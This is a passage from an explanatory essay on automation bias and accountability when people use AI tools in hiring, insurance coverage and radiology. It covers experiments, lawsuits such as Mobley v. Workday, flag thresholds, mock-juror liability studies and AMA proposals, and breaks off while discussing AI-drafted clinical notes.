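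A low opinion of the tool only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes shifted choices by only 4 per cent on average, while the opposite bias shifted them by 49 per cent. They may have been on guard only against the prejudice they had heard of. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, but the participants were members of the public, not professional recruiters. The researchers argued in a Brookings article that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with this problem.

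### Professional recruiters

Professionals who were rewarded for accuracy behaved differently. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 freelance recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. He paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, and asked the recruiters to select applicants on mathematical ability alone, so he could check every answer. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

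Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work alone or with one of three tools, and told those given a tool how accurate it was. The results below are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Tool | Followed the tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

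Dell'Acqua concludes that a better tool can make people less careful and less accurate than a worse one would, but the evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak. The gap between recruiters with the 75 per cent tool and those with the 85 per cent tool is about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap is larger on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were, but it is only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with the better tool did worse than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the better tool did slightly better than those with no AI.

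The evidence about effort is stronger, but it suggests that the weaker tool increased effort rather than that the better tool reduced it. Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters working alone, while those with the weaker tool spent ten seconds more.

The recruiters also used their control often. Accepting every proposal from the 85 per cent tool would have made them right about 85 per cent of the time, but by overriding it when they saw fit, they were right only 74 per cent of the time. By the employer's own standard, they trusted the tool too little. The 53 per cent figure for the weaker tool is oddly low, because two independent judges who are right 72 and 75 per cent of the time would agree on about 61 per cent of candidates if their mistakes were unrelated. Either these recruiters deliberately disagreed with the tool or the measure missed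 some agreement, but the figure is not a sign of deference.

The weaker tool raised accuracy by about three percentage points among recruiters who reported considerable experience in the field, and by almost nothing among the others. The experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect tool, because they kept overruling it.

The recruiters did not have to judge what the firm should look for. Dell'Acqua told them in the instructions that the firm would deal separately with every goal other than mathematical ability. In Walton's terms, they exercised judgement over verification and acceptance, but the ends were already settled. Even a recruiter who got every answer right would not have considered whether maths is what makes a good software engineer. Dell'Acqua also asked the recruiters whether they felt personally responsible for their decisions, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

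Other research suggests that an override is not always a good sign. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who made more exceptions to a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports from a field experiment that recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

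Nobody seems to have repeated Wilson and colleagues' experiment with professional recruiters, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system it came from. In its summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) said they had "largely ignored AI advice".

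These professionals rejected some of the advice, but their decisions were still discriminatory because they were no more likely to reject biased advice than fair advice. A manager who checked how often staff overrode the tool would have found nothing wrong. But a person can reject half of a tool's proposals on instinct, without asking what the tool was designed to achieve, and then they have thought no more carefully about the proposals they reject than about those they accept.

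The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters' ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies there; Kaya works for the company. For each vacancy, recruiters see a list of recommended candidates, which they can skip, and can then search a database of over 180,000 CVs that hides names, photographs and gender. The tool's own lists were less fair to both sexes than those recruiters made without it. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

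This result concerns gender, not race, so it does not replicate Wilson and colleagues' finding. The recruiters also chose which vacancies to use the tool for, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so some of the difference may be due to the vacancies. Still, these professionals were free to ignore the tool, and they used it and then searched beyond its recommendations. Jobindex had trained the tool on whether candidates responded well to being contacted, so a "good match" partly meant someone who would welcome the approach, and an employer might define it differently. A recruiter who only worked down the list would have adopted Jobindex's definition, but one who also searched the database could find people the tool had ranked low.

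Kaya and Bogers also cite a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted a human expert's recommendations more than an AI's. This counts against Walton's expectation that people will accept criteria more readily from software, though a tool that writes fluent reasons might be more persuasive than one that only gives a recommendation.

### Mobley v. Workday

In all of these studies, a person looked at the candidates before deciding, but Derek Mobley claims that often nobody looked at him. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and employers who use Workday's recruiting software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that he alleges the software blocked him before the employers could consider him.

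Other applicants have since joined the case. They allege, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, that Workday's tools scored and ranked applicants and sometimes rejected them automatically, and that this had a disparate impact on older people, disabled people and some racial groups. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The plaintiffs say the software relies on indirect signs such as gaps in employment.

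Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), it says that its technology uses only job qualifications and not traits such as race, age or disability. This could be true without settling the matter, because a two-year gap is part of someone's career history, and a tool could count it against them without any data on the illness behind it. Someone still has to decide how much weight the gap should get.

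The rulings so far concern whether the plaintiffs may sue a software company that was not their prospective employer. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. They alleged that employers had delegated to its software their traditional role of screening applicants and rejecting some. The court later let people join a collective claim about age if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and were at least 40 at the time. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining.

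On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended lawsuit. Claims under California's employment law and the federal law on disability can go ahead, but she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that many of the plaintiffs did not live in California or apply for jobs there. Duane Morris explains that the plaintiffs overcame this by alleging that the scores and rejections came from systems that Workday built, trained and ran at its California headquarters. In the latest ruling, the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a decision allowing disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Morse (2026) reported this ruling on 6 July in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*.

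For now, the court accepts that a vendor might share legal responsibility for a rejection. That responsibility is a form of accountability, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone at Workday or the employers ever considered how much a gap in employment should count.

The court has not yet examined the facts that determine whether the recruiters had control. If the software rejected Mobley automatically, no recruiter had even nominal control over that rejection, although someone at the employer may have had some control earlier, when choosing the settings. If the software only ranked him low and the recruiters stopped reading before they reached his name, they had control but didn't use it. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) can't settle the question, because it reports on a different vendor's tools.

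### nH Predict

The clearest allegation that staff were not free to override a score comes from health insurance. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database to forecast how many days of care the patient will need, for example in a nursing home after an operation.

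HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. In 2022, at 91, he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action that began in November 2023, the same month the health news site STAT published an investigation into the system.

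According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the forecast. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, regardless of what the patient's own doctor had said.

A 1 per cent target allows a case manager to depart from a 20-day forecast by only about five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to her patients as a group, she would have slightly more freedom. With 25 patients forecast to stay 20 days each, she could allow five extra days in total. One patient with an infected wound might use all five, and she would then risk her job if another patient needed longer.

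UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This reply and the account of the target could both be true, because a person may formally make every decision and still have to agree with the forecast to keep her job.

In February 2025, the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the breach-of-contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether they did. HEALTH CARE un-covered lists UnitedHealth among three large insurers facing such lawsuits. No court has found that the forecasts replaced the clinicians' judgement.

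The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time. Many posts about the case give the 90 per cent figure as nH Predict's error rate. On the plaintiffs' numbers, 200 of every 100,000 denials would be appealed and 180 overturned. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, and the patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. But a company that loses nine appeals out of ten has good reason to review the denials that nobody challenged.

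If the account of the target is right, the case managers had only nominal control. It would be unfair to say that they failed to exercise judgement, since the company threatened to discipline them for acting on it. But it is easy to find somebody else to hold responsible, because whoever set the target decided to treat a forecast as a limit. A forecast based on past patients reflects how long they stayed, and some of them may have gone home early because their insurance ran out. It doesn't show how long the next patient ought to stay. The managers who set the target took a position on that question and can be asked to defend it. So nH Predict is poor evidence for a responsibility gap, even if everything the plaintiffs allege is true.

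A threatened case manager arguably still has control, since she could approve the extra days and accept the consequences. She may deserve some blame if she doesn't, as people sometimes blame employees who go along with something wrong to keep their jobs, and a threat of a reprimand excuses less than a threat of dismissal. But UnitedHealth could not cite her freedom to defy the threat as evidence that clinicians were making the decisions.

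HEALTH CARE un-covered describes another lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one per second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, the doctors cannot have read the files, and nobody exercised medical judgement over the individual claims. Whether the doctors had real control that they did not use, or control in name only, depends on what would have happened to a doctor who stopped to open a file.

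## A radiologist and an AI flag

A radiologist usually has more room to disagree with software than UnitedHealth's case managers allegedly had. Suppose a 50-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with symptoms of a stroke. His doctors want to give him t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, but it would make a bleed in the brain worse, so they first order a CT scan to check for one. Software marks the scan as abnormal, and a radiologist then reads it. She can see the same images, and nobody has told her to agree with the software. The software is a descriptive tool in Zeiser's sense, since it recommends no treatment, but somebody had to decide how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it.

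### The threshold behind a flag

Suppose the software estimates the probability that each scan shows a bleed, and flags the scan if the probability is above a threshold. Suppose also that the probabilities are calibrated, so that 10 per cent of scans given a probability of 0.10 show a bleed. The best threshold then depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm.

Call the probability *p*, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN (FP and FN stand for false positive and false negative), and count correct results as costing nothing. A flag turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of not flagging is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is better when the first of these is smaller than the second, which is the case when

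*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The choice of threshold depends only on how bad a missed bleed is relative to a false alarm. A threshold of 0.10 means counting one miss as being as bad as 9 false alarms, and a threshold of 0.02 means counting it as being as bad as 49. If 100 scans each have a 0.05 probability of showing a bleed, about five of them will show one. Software with a threshold of 0.02 flags all 100, which catches those five but also raises about 95 false alarms. Software with a threshold of 0.10 flags none of them. Both could run on the same model, so two people can agree about the scans and still prefer different thresholds because they disagree about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bleed.

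The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the radiologist does with it. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of 3,902 scans from an emergency department, found that radiologists could often dismiss false flags easily. The software also detected eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed. A very low threshold makes sense if a false flag takes a few seconds to dismiss, but the threshold should be higher if a false flag delays t-PA for a patient who needs it or leads to another scan.

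Whoever set the threshold may not have thought about any of this. One common method is to maximise the sum of sensitivity (the share of bleeds that the software flags) and specificity (the share of clean scans that it doesn't flag). This implicitly gives all the bleeds together the same weight as all the clean scans together. The 3,902 scans included 176 with bleeds, or about 21 clean scans for every bleed, so the method would treat one miss as being as bad as about 21 false alarms. At a hospital where one scan in 100 shows a bleed, the figure would be 99. An engineer could set the threshold this way without asking how bad a miss is, in which case nobody would have decided how many false alarms a miss should count for.

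The radiologist may not know the threshold either. A flag can look the same on her screen whether the threshold is 0.02 or 0.10, so she can't tell whether it means that a bleed is fairly likely or only possible. Experience may not teach her much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later found that only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct and that it missed two thirds of the cases. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which made these errors hard for them to notice.

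For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 16 patients at a Belgian university hospital. One radiologist raised the problem of being liable for a system that radiologists cannot modify or audit. Another complained that the software never indicates uncertainty.

A hospital could roughly estimate the trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms that a threshold implies if the vendor supplied results for more than one setting. Suppose a lower setting catches three more bleeds and raises 60 more false alarms per 1,000 scans. A hospital that chooses it accepts 20 more false alarms for each extra bleed caught. This comparison works even if the software's scores are not calibrated probabilities.

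Other choices are harder to detect than a threshold. Sánchez discusses an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on patients' health to measure how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients. When the auditors simulated a version based on a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor who checked the spending figures would have found them accurate, much as Susan could have checked every candidate's score without finding a mistake.

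A radiologist is better placed than that doctor because she can examine the scan herself. The software's threshold determines which scans are flagged, but she applies her own standard when deciding what to write in her report. If she reads every scan as carefully as she would without the software, it makes little difference who set the threshold. Experiments can test whether radiologists manage to do this.

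### Readers who see a wrong result

On average, AI helps radiologists find more cancers. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

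Experiments that plant mistakes in the AI's output are less reassuring. The best known is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

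| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread most of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to hospitals. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than radiologists would meet in practice, and no patient depended on the answers.

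Missing flags can also mislead readers. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is real, raising the threshold for a flag leaves more cancers unflagged and makes readers less likely to find them than if they had worked alone.

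*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent experiment with pathologists, found less deference, with clear automation bias in only about 7 per cent of cases. The pathologists did better with AI than without it, but they were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first impressions. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors worse.

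*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists who gave a second opinion on a mammogram after either an AI or a colleague had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers, but it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. That threshold lowered final accuracy even though the second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues.

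Physicians also defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Training may not remove the problem. In another experiment, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a large language model. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The experiment had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

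The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. This may help explain why flags on images have done better in trials than written diagnoses. A radiologist can check a flag by looking at the marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness takes about as much thought as making one. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for a trial in which access to GPT-4, now an old model, barely changed physicians' scores on difficult cases (76 per cent with it, 74 per cent without), even though the model alone scored 92 per cent. Nobody has tested the explanation directly.

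These experiments mostly count right and wrong answers, which can't show whether a reader has made a judgement her own. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* comes closer, because it reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for changing their ratings or their confidence after seeing the AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. Others trusted the AI over their own first judgement. When trainees kept their rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI.

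A trainee who looks again and sees a small cluster of white specks can show it to a colleague and explain why it worries her. Another trainee who changes the rating because the software is usually right might write an identical report, but she could answer for the finding only by pointing to the software. She might still be acting reasonably, since deferring to the software could be best for the patient if it is better than she is. But she would have used her judgement to decide whether to trust the software, not to interpret the mammogram.

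### Whether unaided skill declines

A radiologist is free to overrule the software, but she can only judge well when to do so if she can still read a scan without it. The main evidence that doctors lose this kind of ability comes from colonoscopy, where software can draw a box around suspicious growths as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a study of four centres in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent after.

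That is a large drop in three months, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to groups at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each one.

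*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial, did not find the same effect. It measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. According to Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in how well they performed on their own. The two studies used different measures and few doctors, so they don't settle whether skill declines, let alone whether the same would happen to radiologists.

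Doctors are worried all the same. A survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, found that 81 per cent of physicians used AI in their work and 88 per cent were concerned about losing skills (AMA, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026). Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports 77 per cent from another survey.

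Some experienced doctors doubt that such losses matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls that his generation worried about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, they no longer need to. Robert Wachter makes a similar point about the stethoscope in Rosenbluth's article. But Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI differs from these tools because people must supervise it for as long as it is in use. A model can get worse as patients and equipment change, and somebody has to be able to notice when it does.

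If skill does decline, the cause of the decline also affects who is to blame. A radiologist who stopped reading scans without the software out of laziness has no excuse for missing its mistake. She has more of an excuse if her hospital required her to use the software on every scan and left her no time to read any without it. The hospital then has to explain why it expected her to supervise the software.

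### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

A doctor is negligent if she falls short of the care and skill that other doctors ordinarily use. Sánchez explains that AI makes this standard uncertain, because doctors do not yet customarily use it and are not yet negligent if they don't. A radiologist may be liable for the wrong diagnosis if she follows a wrong flag, or for ignoring information she had if she rejects a correct one.

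Experiments with mock jurors have tested the second possibility. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in the journal *NEJM AI* with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether to side with the patient. The descriptions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, published a second one in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which the AI had always flagged the bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports the results of that study. The table covers the brain bleed cases from both studies.

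| Study | What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also found no bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear is wrong | about 33% |
| 2025 | AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| 2026 | AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, knowing this | 75% |
| 2026 | AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once without AI and again with it | 53% |

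In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that in the earlier study's lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. He adds that fewer jurors ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew its error rate.

The 2026 study had 282 participants. Of the 142 told about one reading, 106 sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 told about two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, though with groups this small it could plausibly be between 11 and 33. One paragraph of AJMC's article reports this result the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.

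In both versions, the radiologist saw the flag and wrongly decided there was no bleed, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The only difference was that in one version she had already read the scan without the software. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a possible explanation, that jurors may reward the deliberate process of reading twice and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The first part is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the case, because the radiologist who read once overruled the machine. Jurors may instead have thought that anyone who overrules a warning should have looked especially carefully.

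If so, jurors cared about something like authorship. The radiologist who read twice had formed her own view before the software could influence it, so she could better explain why she rejected the flag. On Walton's account she is more fully the author of her report, yet jurors blamed her less, perhaps because someone who has judged carefully can have a good answer even when the judgement is wrong.

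Real trials could go differently. The participants read a short description online, heard no expert witnesses and did not have to persuade one another. They also knew from the start that the bleed was there, which makes any flag look more reliable than it would have that night. The studies asked only about misses, not about a radiologist who follows a false flag and withholds t-PA from a patient who needed it.

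Even so, radiologists who hear of such results have a reason to follow up flags they don't believe. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine", meaning tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. Among scans that only just pass a threshold of 0.02, 49 out of 50 flags are false alarms. A radiologist who orders another test for all 50, in case she is sued over the one that is correct, is letting the software's threshold replace her own judgement about when a test is worthwhile, and perhaps nobody at the hospital has examined that threshold. Sánchez treats the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

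The radiologist still has real control, since most of the flags she rejects will never lead to a lawsuit, but rejecting a flag is riskier for her than accepting one.

### The liability sink

In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society (MPS), a British not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors and dentists when patients make claims against them, published a paper warning about this dilemma. The MPS argues, as quoted by Phillips (2026) in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, that a clinician who rejects a suitable AI recommendation may be accused of negligence, while one who follows an unsuitable recommendation may become a "liability sink", the obvious person to sue, despite having little control over how the system reached its conclusion.

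A liability sink is an accountability problem because the person who pays may be paying for other people's mistakes as well as her own. It can coexist with the gap that concerns Walton. If a radiologist pays damages for a bleed she missed because the AI didn't flag it, the patient is compensated, but it may still be true that nobody considered whether a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms or 49.

The MPS wants the law to put more of the liability on the companies that make AI. In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. But courts have held that software is not a product under the Act, so it would cover a smart fridge with AI inside it but not a program that reads scans on a hospital's computers. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the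 subject.

The MPS has an obvious interest in this, because it protects the people patients would otherwise sue. Phillips, who writes for a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys, agrees that doctors are in an impossible position if they have neither the time nor the knowledge to assess the tools they use. But she defends negligence law because it lets a court examine everyone involved. A court could blame the hospital for buying a tool without testing it and the manufacturer for exaggerating its accuracy. She also worries about patients, who have no say in which tools a hospital uses and may find that the manufacturer is bankrupt or in another country. A rule that protected the doctor and left only the manufacturer to sue would not help them.

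She acknowledges a practical weakness in her argument. Courts have hardly begun to apply negligence law to medical AI, so nobody knows what it requires. Sánchez cites an article by Sokol reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors who accept or reject a recommendation to record a reason other than the fact that the system made it. This is sensible, but a doctor could write a plausible reason afterwards, and a radiologist who does not know the threshold cannot explain how much weight a flag deserved.

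### The AMA's division of responsibility

In the United States, the AMA has proposed rules for dividing the responsibility. In a non-binding framework of 13 October 2026, it first addressed AI that performs clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

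Later that month, the AMA set out in more detail who should be responsible for what when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It holds that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI each have distinct duties, and that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

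The criteria in the October framework are close to the control and knowledge conditions that philosophers use, and they give a reasonable answer for the flag. The radiologist has authority over her report and can look at the scan, so she should answer for a careless reading. She has no authority over the threshold and may not know what it is, so whoever set it, or whoever at the hospital agreed to it, should answer for that. Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap could accept this division, since somebody answers for each part of the outcome. Walton would reply that these people ought to have exercised judgement, but that this doesn't mean any of them did.

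The AMA's legislative demands go further than its framework. On 9 November its House of Delegates voted to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use a tool as its maker intended but harm a patient. Liability would fall on manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals or insurers that make a tool compulsory.

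Together, these demands could protect a physician whether or not she follows the software. A law that protected every refusal would cover a radiologist who rejected a correct flag after careful thought as well as one who dismissed it without looking. The AMA lobbies for physicians, so its proposals unsurprisingly reduce their liability, but the worry behind them has some support. Bettelheim's report on the mock jurors quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who wrote in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

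Other groups also want someone else to carry more of the burden. Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor how well their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can protect themselves by contract. In an Alabama wrongful death case that Bettelheim describes, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

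That clause uses the doctor's freedom to refuse as a reason to excuse the company. This reasoning makes sense for a diagnosis the doctor could have checked, but not for choices she could neither see nor change. If it applied to the flag, a vendor could set the threshold at 0.10, tell nobody, and excuse itself by citing the radiologist's final say when an unflagged patient with a probability of 0.08 turned out to have a bleed.

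Patients seem to want a doctor to be responsible in any case. The patients Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed consistently attributed responsibility to physicians, and one insisted that there must be a physician behind the decision. This is a reason to keep the radiologist answerable to the patient, but it doesn't require her to pay for everything that goes wrong. A hospital could pay the compensation while she explains what she saw and why she rejected the flag.

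She could explain more if she knew how the software's threshold was set. The AMA wants the law to make companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The data would have to cover several thresholds, because a hospital could not work out from a single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures how many extra false alarms it was accepting for each extra bleed detected. In the AMA's survey, 85 per cent of physicians wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI, and a radiologist with a say could ask for those data before the hospital signed the contract.

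## A doctor and an AI-drafted message or note

A radiologist who sees an AI flag still writes her own report, but AI now drafts text for other doctors. More than 100 health systems use generative models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. AI scribes record appointments and draft the clinical notes. In both cases the doctor can change any of the text before it goes out under her name.

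### From the conversation to the signature

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a painful knee and mentions, as she is leaving, that she has lost weight and feels tired all the time. At this point the doctor has more information than the scribe, because she can also see that the patient looks pale.

The scribe then reduces a 15-minute conversation to a page. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that this takes interpretation as well as transcription. Much of what people say in a consulting room doesn't belong in a note, and a draft that includes a patient's knee problem but omits their weight loss reflects a judgment about what mattered in the visit. The doctor sees the finished draft but doesn't see that selection being made.

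When she reviews the draft, she can see some mistakes in the text, such as a mention of the left knee when the pain was in the right. But the draft omits the weight loss, and she will notice that only if she remembers the remark. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, makes this point about omissions in general. Emphasis is even harder to check. A draft might mention the weight loss in its last line, after three paragraphs about the knee. Every sentence would be true and nothing would be missing, but the next doctor to read it might think the weight loss was minor.

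Once a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, colleagues will rely on it, and most of them cannot check it against the conversation with the patient. A speaker's slides published by the National Academies illustrate how a mistake could spread. A doctor signs a faulty note in five seconds between patients, and another AI tool later summarises the file and treats the mistake as confirmed history.

A doctor answering a portal message can check the draft against the patient's own words, which are still on the screen. But she may read the draft before she has formed her own view, whereas a doctor using a scribe has already talked to the patient. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, think this order could matter a great deal. If a doctor starts from a fluent account that already includes a diagnosis, its causes and a plan, she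 may only check whether that account is plausible. Xu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and say that testing it would require comparing these doctors with others who think about the case before they see the draft.

### Replies to patients

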